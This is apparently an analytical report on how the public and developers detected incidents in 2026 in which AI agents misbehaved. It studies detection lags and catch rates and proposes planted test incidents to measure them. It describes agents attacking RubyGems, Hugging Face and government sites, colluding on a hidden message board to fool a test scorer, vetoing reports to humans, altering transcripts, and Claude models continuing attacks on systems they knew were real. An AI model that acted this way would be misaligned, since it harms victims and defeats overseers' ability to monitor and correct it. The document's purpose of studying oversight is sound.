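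The detection lags depend on which dates are used. DseWiki's could be 9, 28 or 103 days, depending on whose detection counts. Start dates are also uncertain. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) dates the RubyGems activity from 5 May, which would make that lag a week instead of a day. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) places the DseWiki episode in spring 2024, which would make its lag more than two years.

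### An attack that RubyGems saw but couldn't explain

RubyGems is a public registry where programmers share packages of Ruby code. On 11 May 2026, agents uploaded hundreds of malicious packages to it. The registry's security team was already responding when it announced the attack the next day, and it paused new sign-ups.

The explanation came four months later, on 11 September, when Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026) attributed the packages to OpenAI's agents in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*. All three had worked on the DseWiki report. Their analysis relied on the packages, which anyone could still read.

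Willison (2026) summarizes the evidence in a post also called *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*. Many packages had "oai" in their name, author field or email address, and the code looked AI-written. The agents also sought files like those the DseWiki agents had sought, and used similar tricks to get them. Willison finds this similarity the most convincing evidence, since OpenAI had confirmed that the DseWiki agents were its own. That seems right, because the packages predate any public description of those agents.

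The delay may have done some harm. The agents had tried to steal users' access keys through a flaw that RubyGems didn't know about, and the registry fixed it only in July, after someone discovered it independently. Kitts and colleagues don't know whether any of the attempts succeeded. They also found the agents were using RubyGems again in June, so the pause in sign-ups had not kept them away for long.

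OpenAI had not told RubyGems about its agents. Willison sees two possible reasons, both bad: OpenAI still couldn't find the attack in its own records, or it had found the attack and said nothing. The first is quite plausible, because OpenAI also took until August or September to discover several other incidents from June. The company was investigating the attack by 15 September (Kovacs, 2026, *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack*).

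### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face caught the year's best-known attack using evidence that the public could not see. On 8 July, OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a difficult cybersecurity test. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone, but roughly 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Many of them had tasks they could not complete as intended. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so they could fool it.

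The attack began on Saturday 11 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published the following Thursday, dates the detection to "earlier this week". The company detected the intruders through a combination of security alerts, which it sorts with a language model. Its staff then had AI agents analyze more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of days. The intruders had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no sign that they had tampered with its public models.

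Something other than detection may have ended the attack. METR reports that activity declined after many agents' runs stopped on 12 July, and the investigators don't know why so many stopped then. Hugging Face has since improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had delayed its response.

Hugging Face could tell that an AI system was responsible, but not which model it ran on or who was running it. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, later said that when people think of cyberattacks, "we don't think about a company like OpenAI" (quoted in Tuquero, 2026, *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans*). Willison dates OpenAI's discovery of the attack to 19 July, three days after Hugging Face published its account. OpenAI confirmed its role on 21 July. According to Stanciuc, it has since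 acknowledged that earlier signals could have prevented the intrusion.

None of the roughly 1,200 agents on the message board alerted OpenAI, and investigators found only a handful that considered it, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*. If each agent had decided independently, zero reports from 1,200 agents would suggest a reporting rate below about 0.25%. But the agents influenced one another. When one proposed contacting a real person, another vetoed the idea and the first obeyed.

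The agents on the board were also a selected group, since most of the tens of thousands in the test never joined it. In Google DeepMind's experiment with mathematical problems, by contrast, 24 of 100 agents objected to cheating. The figure of "none" also covers only what the investigators found. They had to rely on AI systems that sometimes missed evidence, and agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts.

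### Failed probes of government websites

Agents also tried to break into public websites while doing routine research. Cable and colleagues, writing for Transluce, searched the public records of the scanning service urlquery.net and found hacking attempts against three data providers between 25 May and 21 June 2026. The targets were the University of New Mexico's digital library, a statistics site called Data USA, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government agency. The agents turned to hacking after failing to get the data by ordinary means.

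Shared targets, tactics and timing link the attempts on Data USA and the Australian agency to the DseWiki agents. Each attempt was small, and none appears to have succeeded. The same records contain similar searches for data, made as early as 6 March, well before anyone outside had reported stray agents, and as late as 16 September.

A week later, the group reported two more failed attempts. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu et al., 2026) describes more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education site on 17 June, including one crude hacking attempt. The agents were apparently answering a question from a public test made by Google, about which of four states had the most school counselors relative to the number of students bullied over their race. More than 10,000 requests carried a tag beginning with "oai", and 99.6% of those fitted that question.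 Transluce told the department on 25 September, 100 days later, and the department said it had seen no effect on its services.

The Canadian case is less certain. A Portuguese web archive recorded 899 requests to Library and Archives Canada on 28 May and 9 June, mostly searching for divorce records from 1905 to 1911. Thirteen contained attack code. Transluce did not confidently attribute the requests to OpenAI, and Canada saw no indication of a compromise, according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI agents tried to hack a Canadian government website, research firm says* (2026).

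Public records can also be too incomplete to establish how far an agent got. In *Rogue Agents Investigation*, Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026) describe an investigation in which the security firm Asymmetric Security spent 48 hours examining only public data. The firm found that agents had reached some staging environments, the test versions of websites that developers use before publishing. Some records were erased or inaccessible, so the firm could not rule out that agents had accessed sensitive data.

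In *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites*, Smalley (2026) reports that the software tried to scrape 55 sites, and notes that no outside expert had confirmed the findings. Most of the data was public, and OpenAI described much of the activity as routine research.

The public learned of the most serious Australian case from the government. On the day of Transluce's first report, the prime minister announced that OpenAI's agents had got into several government websites. One agent had gained unauthorized access to non-public information, according to *OpenAI Agents Probed Websites for Vulnerabilities While Fetching Public Data* (Kovacs, 2026). Smalley reports that OpenAI had known about this breach since mid-August. Outsiders found failed attempts in public records, but the public learned of this successful one through the developer and the victim.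 That may be typical, because an agent that gets into a system leaves much of the evidence inside it.

### What Anthropic found in its own records

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs in July 2026 and found three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the models were doing exercises in which they had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target. The instructions told them that everything was simulated and that they had no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environments.

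In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web domain matched the fictional target's name. It obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four, it eventually recognized that the system was real but continued anyway.

In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public registry for Python code, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model then used the company's credentials to get further into the company's systems. In the remaining run, an unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped once it concluded that the company was real.

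Six runs were harmful, or about one in 23,500. The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, had identified all three incidents by the next day, and published its account on 30 July. Neither of the two victims it had reached by then had noticed anything.

Outsiders had almost no chance of finding these cases. The package was public for about an hour before PyPI's security software removed it, and the rest of the evidence was in private records. The review covered only cybersecurity tests in which Claude could have reached the internet, and Anthropic was examining its own conduct. The company was discussing an independent review with METR that would include access to all the transcripts.

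### Where outsiders did well

Outsiders were best at catching incidents that left public, lasting and easily searchable traces. The RubyGems packages, the scanning service's records and DseWiki's edit history were all still available months later and contained repeated names or requests that a computer could match. The comments on r/changemyview were also public for months, but they contained nothing obvious for readers to search for.

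The public could not catch what happened in private channels. Nobody outside OpenAI could read the Hugging Face attackers' message board while the agents were using it. Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025) reports a similar problem in a case where suspected Chinese state hackers used Claude Code against about 30 organizations and broke into several. Most of the evidence of such break-ins is on the victims' own systems, where the public can't see it.

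Short-lived traces are nearly as hard to catch. A volunteer who checks a site once a week, at a random time, has a 1 in 168 chance of seeing something that is up for only an hour. If a hundred volunteers did this independently, there would be a 45% chance that at least one of them saw it, and someone who saw it would still have to recognize it. Harm can also happen too quickly for a report to prevent it. The Hugging Face attack was winding down about a day after it began, so even a good volunteer report on the Monday would have come too late.

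For these reasons, outsiders often established what had happened only after the damage was done. Their findings are still useful because RubyGems now knows whom to ask about any keys that may have been stolen, and the Education Department can check its logs for a particular day in June.

Outsiders prevented harm mainly when an agent needed somebody's approval. A maintainer refused malicious code from tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), much as Shambaugh had refused a harmless proposal for matplotlib. AISI detected its agents' misconduct only on the fourth day, 28 July, and then stopped all the runs within an hour. Until then, keeping the malicious code out had depended on the maintainer's judgment.

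### Did public pressure make developers look harder?

There is good evidence that one company's disclosure led another to search. Anthropic says it began its review in response to OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July, two days after it appeared. OpenAI's disclosure came five days after Hugging Face went public. But the pressure came from a victim and a competitor, and volunteers had little to do with it.

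The volunteers seem to have affected what OpenAI disclosed more than how hard it searched for incidents. OpenAI was already uncovering old incidents before the DseWiki report, having learned of the Australian breach in mid-August, about three weeks earlier. It published its disclosure procedure and six more cases on 16 September, 12 days after the report. It is hard to credit the volunteers alone for these disclosures, because Alabama's attorney general had already subpoenaed OpenAI and had joined 14 others in asking it to preserve documents about the Hugging Face attack, according to Tuquero.

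Internal records could help settle the matter if they included the date and reason for each search. An auditor could check whether staff proposed a search before or after an outside report, and whether the monitoring budget rose. It would also help to compare developers that volunteers had exposed with similar ones they had not. If both groups increased their monitoring by the same amount, the Hugging Face attack or the threat of new laws would be a better explanation.

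The average time it takes to detect incidents can appear to fall even if nobody has become faster at finding them. Suppose half of all incidents take 10 days to find and the other half take 200. In early December, the only known incidents from October would be the ones that took 10 days. The average for October would therefore be 10 days, compared with 105 for an earlier period whose incidents had all been found. A fair comparison is possible only after the slow-to-detect incidents from both periods have had time to be found.

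The table has the same problem. An incident that began in October and takes 103 days to find will not become public until January at the earliest, so the drop from DseWiki's 103 days to Tencent's 6 may not mean that the public is finding incidents faster.

### Why the table gives no catch rate

The table can't provide a catch rate, the share of all incidents that the public caught, because it can't include incidents that nobody has detected. Suppose outsiders had caught six of eight known incidents. The catch rate would be 75% if those eight were the only incidents, but 6% if there had been 100.

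Developers' reviews can partly fill the gap, since they find incidents without depending on the public. As far as Anthropic knew, no outsider had reported any of its three. But three cases are far too few to establish a rate. If the catch rate is c, the chance that the public misses all three is

(1 − c)³,

which stays above 5% until c reaches about 63%. So these three misses are compatible with a public that catches most incidents, and also with one that catches none.

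OpenAI's notices to more than 100 organizations would be a better sample. For each notice, the company could publish whether an outsider had already reported the activity. The sample would still leave out any activity that OpenAI missed.

### Planting test incidents

Researchers could measure a catch rate more directly by planting incidents. They would run harmless agents on sites whose owners had agreed, have each agent break a rule in a way that leaves a trace, and give a sealed list of the incidents to a third party. Volunteers would know that tests took place, but not when or where. After, say, 60 days, the researchers would open the list and record how far the response to each incident had got, from someone noticing the trace to someone stopping the agent.

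If volunteers caught 12 of 50 planted incidents, the estimated catch rate would be 24%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 14% to 37%. Catching 96 of 400 would give the same estimate and a narrower interval, about 20% to 28%. The rate would also allow a rough estimate of how many real incidents there had been:

real incidents ≈ real incidents caught / catch rate.

If volunteers had caught 30 real incidents in the same period, the estimated total would be about 125. Because this estimate is based on only 50 planted incidents, the true number could easily be anywhere from 80 to 210.

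These estimates depend on which incidents researchers plant. Researchers would naturally model them on known cases, which are the ones somebody caught. If every planted agent gave itself an odd name and posted thousands of times, as on DseWiki, the estimates would overstate how often the public catches agents. Some planted agents should therefore write like ordinary users, some should post only once, and some should delete what they wrote. Researchers should report a separate detection rate for each kind.

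They should also plant some well-behaved agents. Otherwise, a volunteer who reported every account on the site would get a perfect score.

Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* is a decoy service built to find hacking agents. It looks vulnerable, records whoever attacks it, and has logged more than 16 million interactions. The decoy can reveal which agents come to it, but it can't measure how often people notice agents elsewhere.

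Consent would be essential, since the Zurich researchers ran their experiment on r/changemyview without it. Volunteers who know about the tests might also dismiss a real agent as a planted one, much as Claude mistook real companies for part of an exercise. To prevent this, the organizers could respond to each report within an hour or so and say whether it concerns a test. Volunteers would then avoid spending days tracing an operator who turns out to be a researcher, but the organizers would learn much less about how well the public can identify operators.
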